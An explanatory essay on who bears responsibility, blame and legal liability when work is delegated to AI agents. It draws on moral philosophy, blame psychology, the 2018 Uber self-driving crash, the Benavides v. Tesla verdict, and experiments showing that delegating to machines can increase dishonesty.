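# Responsibility, ownership and blame when work is delegated to AI agents

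## Responsibility, ownership and blame: the terms and a worked example

Law, professional rules and ordinary morality all address who is responsible when work delegated to another person goes wrong. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts on files, accounts or other systems, rather than only replying in conversation as a chatbot does. Unlike a human worker, it cannot pay damages or lose a job, so when its work causes harm, attention turns to the people and companies around it: the delegator, who gave it the task; the developer, who made the model or tool; the deployer, the organisation that put it to use or offered it to others; and often a reviewer, who signed off the result. How responsible each of them feels may not match how much others blame them or whether they are legally liable.

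### Two hundred payments

In an invented example, a clerk at a building firm asks an agent to prepare the week's 200 supplier payments. The agent matches the invoices to orders and fills in a payment file. A manager scrolls through the batch and approves it after four minutes, or 1.2 seconds per payment. One payment of 38,000 euros goes to the wrong account because the agent took the account number from an emailed invoice, and it differed from the one in the firm's supplier register. The firm cannot recover the money and still owes the supplier.

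The clerk's request, the agent's copying and the manager's click all caused the loss, in the sense that the money would have stayed where it was had any one of them not happened. But causing a harm is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They contributed to the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame for it.

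Felt responsibility is how far a person regards an outcome as their own doing, whatever others think. The clerk may feel that the mistaken payment was his doing while the manager attributes it to bad software, or the other way round. Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. Here it concerns the whole payment run, including the 199 payments that went through correctly. A clerk can feel responsible for the error without feeling that the batch was his.

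Blame is other people's judgment that someone is at fault. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it. Here it falls first on the manager, because her name is on the approval. Liability is the legal duty to pay or undergo punishment, and it may well fall on a company that nobody in the accounts office has blamed.

Everyday speech uses "responsible" for nearly all of these. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, left the word out of their model of blame because they found it "hopelessly equivocal". They cite research that found the term had been used for measures of at least four different things: wrongfulness, causality, foreknowledge and intentionality. It can also mean duty. A firm whose policy makes the manager "responsible for agent payments" may mean that she ought to check the payments, that she will take the blame if one goes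 wrong, or that she will cover the loss.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had enough control or freedom in acting. It goes back to Aristotle, who, according to the encyclopedia, held that a voluntary act must originate in the person who does it. The knowledge (or "epistemic") condition requires that the person was suitably aware of what they were doing. If nobody involved in a harm meets both conditions, the result may be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which, some philosophers argue, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

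The manager seems to meet the control condition, since nobody moved her hand. Whether she meets the knowledge condition is harder to judge. The literature lists four things a person might need to be aware of: the act itself, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives to it. She knew that she was approving 200 payments and that she could decline, but not that she was sending 38,000 euros to a stranger. In that respect she resembles the man in the encyclopedia's example who presses what he thinks is a light switch but starts a treadmill, causing a woman standing on it to fall and break an arm.

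Ignorance does not always excuse a person, though, because the person can be to blame for it. The philosopher Holly Smith introduced the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that causes a person's own later ignorance. The man at the treadmill would have committed one if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, and the manager may have committed one by scrolling through 200 lines in four minutes.

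Michael Zimmerman and others have argued, controversially, that people are to blame for unwitting wrongs much less often than is generally supposed. They reason that someone who acts from ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. Nobody chooses beliefs at will, so that blame must trace back to some earlier act, such as not reading the booklet. The same conditions apply to that act, so it is blameworthy only if the person knew at the time that it was wrong and that it might leave them ignorant. On this argument, the manager can be blamed for the payments only if at some moment she thought, in effect, "I ought to check these and I am not going to." If fifty clean batches had taught her to trust the agent, and she never thought of checking, she is not to blame.

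Many philosophers reply that this demands too much. A babysitter who forgets a child's food allergy and feeds her the wrong thing seems blameworthy, even though the allergy was not on the babysitter's mind. If only conscious thoughts counted, people could avoid blame by not thinking. On more permissive views, a dormant belief is enough, or even just the ability to have found out. This reply looks stronger than the sceptical argument in the case of a reviewer. The manager surely knows, in the dormant sense, that account numbers can be wrong and that the approval step exists to catch such errors. But the sceptical argument does identify a real feature of delegation, which is that a long run of good results makes the reviewer less likely ever to have the guilty thought.

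### How people arrive at blame

Those are arguments about when blame is deserved. In psychology, the path model of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe describes how people actually assign it. Blame begins when someone notices that an event has broken a norm. The observer then asks whether a person or group caused the event and, if so, whether they did it intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the reasons for it, and good reasons reduce the blame. If it was unintentional, the observer asks whether the person should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether they could have (capacity, which covers both foreseeing the event and being able to stop it). Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) described an earlier version of the theory as a "step model" because each question builds on the ones before, so it makes no sense to ask about intention if nobody caused the event.

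The evidence for this order is fairly good. In one set of experiments, Guglielmo and Malle told participants about bad events and let them ask any questions they liked. People asked first who caused the event, then whether it was intentional, and then, if it was, about the reasons. For unintentional events, they often asked about prevention, though people also asked for background and about who else was involved. The order held in a companion experiment even when participants had only two seconds to accept or decline an offered piece of information. There is less direct evidence on obligation, as Malle and colleagues admit, because most studies use stories in which the duty is obvious. The available evidence suggests that people higher in a hierarchy are more strongly expected to prevent bad events and receive more blame.

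The manager's position on this path is uncomfortable. Nobody thinks she misdirected the money on purpose, and her obligation is easy to establish because it follows from her role. Blame then depends on her capacity to prevent the error, which observers tend to judge by picturing what she might have done instead. Malle and colleagues cite a study in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident after the researchers drew attention to a precaution, putting on seat belts. Observers can just as easily picture the manager comparing two numbers.

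In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the path model, Spellman argues that judgments of blame and cause may influence each other through imagined alternatives to what happened. The three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* are consistent with this. Participants rated people with relevant knowledge as more of a cause of an outcome than ignorant people who had acted identically, because they could think of more ways the knowledgeable person might have averted it. If that carries over to the accounts office, a manager who had once attended a course on invoice fraud would look like more of a cause of the lost payment than a colleague who had not, even if both had made the same click.

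If all 200 payments had been correct, she would probably have attracted no blame, since nobody would have looked, yet her approval would have been just as hasty. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which the same reckless act drew harsher blame when the harm was severe than when it was minor. Part of the effect arises because observers infer greater carelessness from a worse result, and part remains after researchers allow for that inference. Malle and colleagues are more guarded about outcome effects and point out that the early studies were hard to replicate. Zimmerman denies that consequences add anything to what a person deserves. If he is right, a firm that disciplines only the approvers whose batches went wrong is largely punishing bad luck.

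Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) included an AI system among the parties who could be blamed, which none of the work above had done. They asked 199 Americans, recruited online, to act as mock jurors in invented accidents involving generative AI, including a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about causation, obligation and capacity, then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The path model predicted the ranking of the parties well. Where two parties had both caused harm unintentionally, the one with more obligation and capacity received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of pairs, against about 58 per cent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. The model predicted the amounts poorly. Parties about whom participants had given identical answers received similar shares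 in only 37 per cent of pairs, against 27 per cent by chance.

Of the 190 participants who passed the checks in both their cases, 36 per cent put some fault on the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the blame again. In the manuscript case, three participants had first given the victim 10 points, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI system 15. One of them moved all 15 points to the deployer. Another ended with 25 for the victim, 30 for the deployer and 45 for the user, so the company that had deployed the system received less blame than before. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI system, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user.

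That 73 per cent is somewhat overstated, because the remaining shares have to grow when one party drops out. Counting only shifts beyond a proportional increase, the figure is 26 of 95, or 27 per cent. The participants were also reading a paragraph on a screen, not sitting on a jury, and had no money at stake. Still, the clerk and the manager are in roughly the same position as the user, and a sizeable minority of observers would apparently shift the software's share of the fault to someone in that position. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone".

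### The feeling that work is one's own

Other people assign blame, but whether the clerk regards the payment run as his own work is a separate psychological question. The standard account comes from management research. In *The State of Psychological Ownership*, Pierce, Kostova and Dirks traced the feeling of ownership to a few basic motives: wanting to have an effect on things, an identity, and a place of one's own. The feeling develops through control over the thing, intimate knowledge of it, and investment of oneself in it. *Antecedents and Consequences of Collective Psychological Ownership* describes later questionnaire measures of the same three routes for the products of teamwork, which were checked on two samples of 210 and 140 team workers.

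Delegating work to an agent can reduce a person's control over the work, their knowledge of it and the effort they put into it. A clerk who entered each payment by hand decided the order of work, knew which suppliers changed banks or disputed invoices, and spent most of a day on the task. With the agent, he writes one instruction. He may keep formal control of the payment run but lose the knowledge and effort that made the work feel like his.

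In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email without help, a proposal with generic AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI "coach". The AI suggested one sentence at a time, only on request, and writers could refuse its suggestions. Felt ownership was about 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale in the assisted tasks, and the sense of effort was about 0.9 lower. When the tool imitated the writer's own style, ownership recovered by about 0.43 points. The unassisted task was always an email and the assisted tasks never were, so some of the drop may be due to the kind of text. The recovery with personal style is stronger evidence because it compares writers doing the same tasks, and it shows that the feeling of ownership can return without the person doing more of the work. This is a reason to be careful about treating a sense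 of ownership over payments as proof that someone has checked them.

### Three kinds of liability

Legal liability depends little on whether anyone felt the batch was their own. Negligence is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take the care they owed. In American law, it generally requires a duty, a breach of it, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damage. Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, liable for the wrongful act of another, typically an employee, even if the first party did nothing wrong. Strict product liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product even without proof of negligence.

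In the payments case, a negligence claim would depend on whether a careful manager would have looked for longer than four minutes. Vicarious liability would let the clerk's and the manager's faults count against the firm. Nguyen and colleagues mention a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64 per cent exceeded the state's 60 per cent threshold for making one defendant liable for the whole loss.

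The agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so it is debatable whether its own "share" should pass to the firm in the same way. The policy argument for doing so is that a company should not escape liability for a task merely by giving it to software instead of a clerk. Strict liability would focus on the product instead of the office. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products released from 9 December 2026. No American state has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products. Even under such a rule, recovery of a lost payment would depend on which kinds of damage the statute covers.

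### A yardstick for the reviewer

An approval on record shows that a named person accepted the work. It does not show whether that person could have changed the outcome. The yardstick for the cases in the following sections comes from no statute and no single theory, though it borrows from the ones above. It asks four things about whoever reviewed or signed:

- Did they have the knowledge to recognise the fault, or a practical way of getting it?
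- Did they have the time to use that knowledge?
- Did they have the power to refuse?
- Did they have something to lose if they let the fault through?

Accountability is real if all four answers are yes, but only formal if the name is on record and any answer is no.

The example so far does not include enough facts to judge the manager's case. Suppose that the batch reached her at ten in the morning and the bank's cut-off was five in the afternoon. She could open the supplier register with one click and hold any single payment without stopping the rest, and a bad loss would count against her at her yearly review. Then she had the time, the information, the authority and a personal stake, and she chose to spend only four minutes. She had time for a full check, which would have taken 100 minutes at 30 seconds a line. She could also have sorted the batch for account numbers that differed from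 the register. If that had turned up three lines, even four minutes would have given her 80 seconds for each. Her accountability is real, and her haste is a fair example of a benighting act.

Now suppose that the batch arrived six minutes before the cut-off, that her screen showed only names and amounts, and that the firm expected her to clear thirty such batches a day. She could still press "reject", though 200 suppliers would then be paid late, and she could still lose her job over a mistake. But she no longer has the knowledge or time she needs, so she has no realistic chance of catching the wrong account. Her accountability is now only formal, and whoever designed the approval step is the better target for blame. The approval log would contain the same entry in both versions. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the time the batch arrived, a copy of the screen and a record of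 her workload that day.

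## The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo SUV that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was in the driver's seat as the "safety driver", whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Like the manager approving supplier payments, she had the authority to stop a machine that was doing the work. Prosecutors later cleared Uber and charged Vasquez with a crime.

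### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car was doing about 44 mph on a lit road. Its sensors tracked Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

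| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Vasquez had just looked down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | Nothing |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first still, then moving along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
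| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | The software held back the brakes for one second |
| About 1 | A bicycle in the car's path | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | An alert sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | A bicycle in the car's path | Vasquez turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although it trained its safety drivers to expect this.

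Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. When avoiding a collision called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software paused to check the hazard and give the driver a chance to act, but did not alert her that it was pausing. After the pause, the car would brake if it could still prevent the crash within those limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

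Removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the collision. The limit on how quickly braking could increase meant that the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The more important failure came earlier, when the software failed for over four seconds to recognize that the pedestrian was crossing.

Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, but in a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, a standard car of the same model also either missed the dummy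 or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking would take priority.

### What Uber left to the driver

All of this made Vasquez the main safeguard in an emergency. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. This estimate accounts for a bend in the road just before the site, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane.

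Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show since 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She did so 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash, and on an earlier lap she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that just before the crash she was attending to the dashboard tablet on which drivers logged events, but the tablet's records show no interaction at that time. Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel, and the penalty was dismissal.

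Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car, one watching the road and the other logging events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had simplified the logging and that the change let it run more cars. The driver now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Other developers, including GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

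Cameras in the cars also filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even these checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

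### Why passive monitors lose attention

The NTSB describes people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. It uses the term "automation complacency" for the drop in watchfulness when a machine rarely fails. The research it cites covers simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency tends to be lower in simple tasks, but people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so they may monitor a more reliable system less attentively. Vasquez had completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode.

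*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on similar findings from aviation. Pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and their skills fade when they no longer practise them. A person who has had nothing to do for an hour must then take over when the situation is hardest to understand. Elish notes that Google's self-driving project changed direction after concluding that it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem".

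This only partly excuses Vasquez. A driver whose mind drifts after half an hour of uneventful driving has not chosen to stop watching, but Vasquez chose to start a television show before leaving for the road. Starting the show was a benighting act, much like the manager's haste over the payments. The NTSB nevertheless treats her distraction as a typical effect of complacency, and in a separate statement its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attributed it to those 73 uneventful trips. This plausibly explains why using the phone came to seem harmless to her, but does not show that she was unable to leave it in her bag. The explanation counts more heavily against Uber, which had already caught 18 drivers doing the same thing and could have predicted that others would.

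### Who answered for the death

Attention turned to the driver within days. Elish quotes Tempe's police chief, who told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" but did not rule out charges against the backup driver. The police later called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019).

The Maricopa County prosecutor had previously worked with Uber and passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County because of the conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office gave no further explanation, so it is impossible to tell whether prosecutors thought Uber had been careful enough or had been careless in a way that Arizona's criminal law did not cover. The letter came eight months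 before the NTSB adopted its report.

Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year's self-driving car death* reports that the county attorney also doubted the video of the collision. In the footage, Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the video. This was damaging for Vasquez because it meant that a driver who was watching could have seen Herzberg much sooner.

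Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The offence was a felony that could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

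The NTSB listed the causes in a similar order, although its purpose was not to assign blame. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

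### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's "moral crumple zone" a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology. She also says operators tend to become "liability sponges", taking on responsibility when a new and complex system leaves it unclear who should answer for a failure. Elish first posted the paper in 2016, two years before the Tempe crash, and based the idea on two earlier accidents.

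One was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. Operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they relied on a misleading indicator, concluded there was too much water, and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core's uranium melted. Newspapers blamed "human error", and the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Yet managers had known about the clogging for weeks, and the commission also described systemic problems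 and called for better control-room design.

The other was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the aircraft. Recovery required pointing the nose down. The nose eventually rose so steeply that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could tell from the control sticks what the other was doing. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. American news reports nevertheless focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the French investigators'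 report.

Elish's claims about such cases are not equally well supported. Her claim that control is spread across designers, managers, regulators and operators holds for both accidents and for Tempe. Her evidence for the claim that blame falls on the nearest human is mainly headlines and official reports about accidents she selected, and she says she is concerned with American perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

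She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that operators are most exposed to blame when an accident is immediately public and they seem to have had a chance to stop it, as was the case with Vasquez.

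The third claim, that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, is the weakest. Elish herself says that Three Mile Island profoundly changed the American nuclear industry. Uber escaped prosecution over the Tempe crash, but its technology still looked flawed. The company stopped road testing everywhere the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car.

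### Misplaced or incomplete?

Vasquez was rightly blamed for failing to watch the road, although Elish regards the blame in such cases as misattributed. By the four tests for a reviewer, Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She could have seen Herzberg, she would have had a few seconds to act, she could brake or steer without permission, and she stood to lose her job.

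The claim that the safety driver had time to react assumes that she would have been watching at the right moment, 39 minutes into a drive on which little had happened. If she had been daydreaming, with her phone in her bag, the case would look much more like what Elish describes. Her name would still have been on the shift record, but Uber would have been relying on attention that people cannot reliably sustain.

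Uber shared the blame, though. A second person in the car might have seen Herzberg or reminded Vasquez to look up. Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented the death or made the impact much gentler, and a routine look at the recordings could have exposed the phone use weeks earlier. In Uber's own simulation, a version of its software from six months after the crash recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The people who made the decisions about these safeguards had months to consider them, whereas Vasquez had seconds to react. They also had the means to find out what their drivers were doing and mostly did not look, which comes close to a benighting act by the company. None of this reduces Vasquez's blame, because blaming one party more does not require blaming another less.

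### How people divide blame between driver and car

A few headlines and one prosecution are weak evidence of how people in general assign blame. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) presented participants with invented cases in which two drivers, human or machine, shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. Participants put more of the blame on whichever driver had made a mistake, human or machine, but when both had, the machine's share fell. In Tempe both the safety driver and the car made mistakes, so the result supports Elish's claim about the nearest human, but only where the human has also made a mistake.

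*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes, even in situations that were harder for the car. This is compatible with Awad and colleagues' finding, although it seems to contradict it, because Franklin and colleagues compared a car driving alone with a person driving alone, while Awad and colleagues put the two together. People may be harsh on a machine driving alone but more lenient when a careless human is beside it.

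Blame can also shift from a person to a machine. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (2020), Hohenstein and Jung had people converse through a messaging app, in some cases with AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants attributed some of the responsibility to the AI and less to the person they were talking to. The stakes were far lower than in a fatal crash, and nobody was assigned to supervise the suggestions, but the experiment is evidence against a general rule that the human always absorbs the blame. These studies all concern observers' judgments and don't address whether people who delegate feel less responsible themselves.

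### A jury that divided the fault

An American jury considered a similar case, involving both a driver and an automated system, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He went through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

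On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded 19.5 million dollars to Benavides Leon's estate and 23.1 million to Angulo, plus 200 million in punitive damages. The defence law firm WSHB described the verdict as the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

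The jury evidently did not accept that a driver's obvious fault clears the manufacturer. But much of the contrast with Tempe comes from the type of proceeding. A civil jury can divide responsibility into percentages, whereas a criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty and cannot record that a company not on trial was a third to blame. Because Uber settled with the family, no civil jury determined its share either. Even in Florida, the jury assigned most of the fault to the nearest human, the driver, though Tesla will have to pay a very large sum if the verdict stands.

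Tesla's supporters now rely on that division of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the jury found the driver "primarily responsible" and that the law gives no basis for punishing the company. The second claim does not follow from the percentages alone. A party can be responsible for a third of a harm and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, so the dispute is about Tesla's conduct.

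Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from 200 million dollars to about 128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the Chamber's case page.

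## Cheating through a machine: experiments on delegation and felt responsibility

Rafaela Vasquez gained nothing from the mistakes of Uber's software, but many people who delegate work stand to profit if the person or machine doing it cuts corners or lies. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people behave worse when they delegate an act than when they carry it out themselves, usually with small sums of money at stake. The experiments with machines build on earlier ones with human delegates.

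### Selfishness through another person

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which players repeatedly either decided how much money to share with another player or hired someone to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when a hired person decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) summarises the explanation as a spreading of responsibility. The player who hires feels less responsible, and the hired person feels he is only carrying out orders, so neither regards the selfish outcome as entirely his own doing. The amounts recipients got are only indirect evidence of how responsible anyone felt.

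Bartling and Fischbacher's own experiment, with students in Zurich, measured whom people hold responsible when they lose out from an unfair choice. In each group of four, the first player could give everyone five points or choose an unfair split that gave nine points each to himself and a second player and one point each to two receivers. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one randomly chosen receiver could give up a point to deduct up to seven from the other players. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, about 2.40 dollars at the time. The receivers stated in advance how they would punish each possible sequence of choices.

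| What happened | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| He delegated, and the second player chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| He delegated, and the second player chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Delegating spared the first player more than two-thirds of the punishment for an unfair split, and the delegate received most of it instead. Receivers still partly blamed the first player, taking over five times as many points from them when the delegate chose unfairly as when the delegate chose fairly, although the first player had simply delegated in both cases.

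Avoiding punishment was also a reason to delegate. When receivers could punish, 56 per cent of first players delegated, against 17 per cent when they could not, with about 35 first players in each version. Delegating earned 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five, and receivers did not learn to punish it more. These players seem to have delegated more to protect their earnings than to ease their conscience, because 66 per cent chose the unfair split themselves when they could not be punished.

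### How much of the outcome belongs to the delegator

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose measuring each player's share of responsibility by how much that player's move raised the probability of the bad outcome. In their main experiment, 17 per cent of first players chose the unfair split directly and another 22 per cent delegated to someone who then chose it, so the probability at the start was about 39 per cent. Of the delegates, 40 per cent chose the unfair split, so delegating raised the probability from 39 to 40 per cent. The delegate's unfair choice then raised it to 100. The delegator caused one point of this 61-point rise and so bears less than 2 per cent of the responsibility under this measure.

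Receivers were harsher on the delegator than this, taking a quarter of the points they deducted from the two players from the delegator. The comparison is rough, because the measure uses what receivers believed about the other players, not what those players did. The delegate's predictability matters because someone who hands a task to a delegate who will almost certainly do wrong has largely settled the outcome. If 93 per cent of delegates had chosen the unfair split, with everything else unchanged, the measure would have put the delegator's share at nearly 80 per cent.

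In another version of the game, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. When it did, he lost 2.98 points to punishment, compared with 4.64 when he chose that split himself. Delegating to the die therefore reduced his punishment, but by less than delegating to a person did. Total punishment was also lower with the die. The two players together lost 3.66 points when the die chose the unfair split and 5.27 when a human delegate did.

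In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether people judge harm differently when a machine imposes it. In their lab experiment, decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. The die had the opposite effect, possibly because a die obviously decides nothing, so the decision to roll it remains the first player's, whereas a machine that performs a task may look enough like a decision-maker to be blamed. If that is right, delegators will escape more blame the more an AI agent appears to choose for itself.

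Feier and colleagues conclude that artificial agents could give people a stronger incentive to delegate sensitive decisions, but people may not act on it. An earlier version of the paper, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), cites a laboratory study in which Gogoll and Uhl found a strong aversion to delegating morally relevant tasks to algorithms.

### Three ways of instructing a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied the honesty of people who delegate. Their main test was the die-roll task, in which participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

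In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple computer program do it. Those who used the program gave their instructions in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each result | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
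| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. Those who delegated behaved almost exactly like the people required to delegate in the first study, so dishonest people choosing to delegate does not fully explain the drop in honesty.

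Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people pass up dishonest gains partly because they do not want to see themselves, or have others see them, as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets a participant cheat without spelling out a lie such as "if the roll is 1, report 6", because the program works out which numbers to change. This gives the participant plausible deniability, since they can tell other people, and perhaps themselves, that they never asked for cheating. The researchers compare this to a ride-hailing company's profit-seeking software, which prompted drivers to move elsewhere to create an artificial shortage and push up fares.

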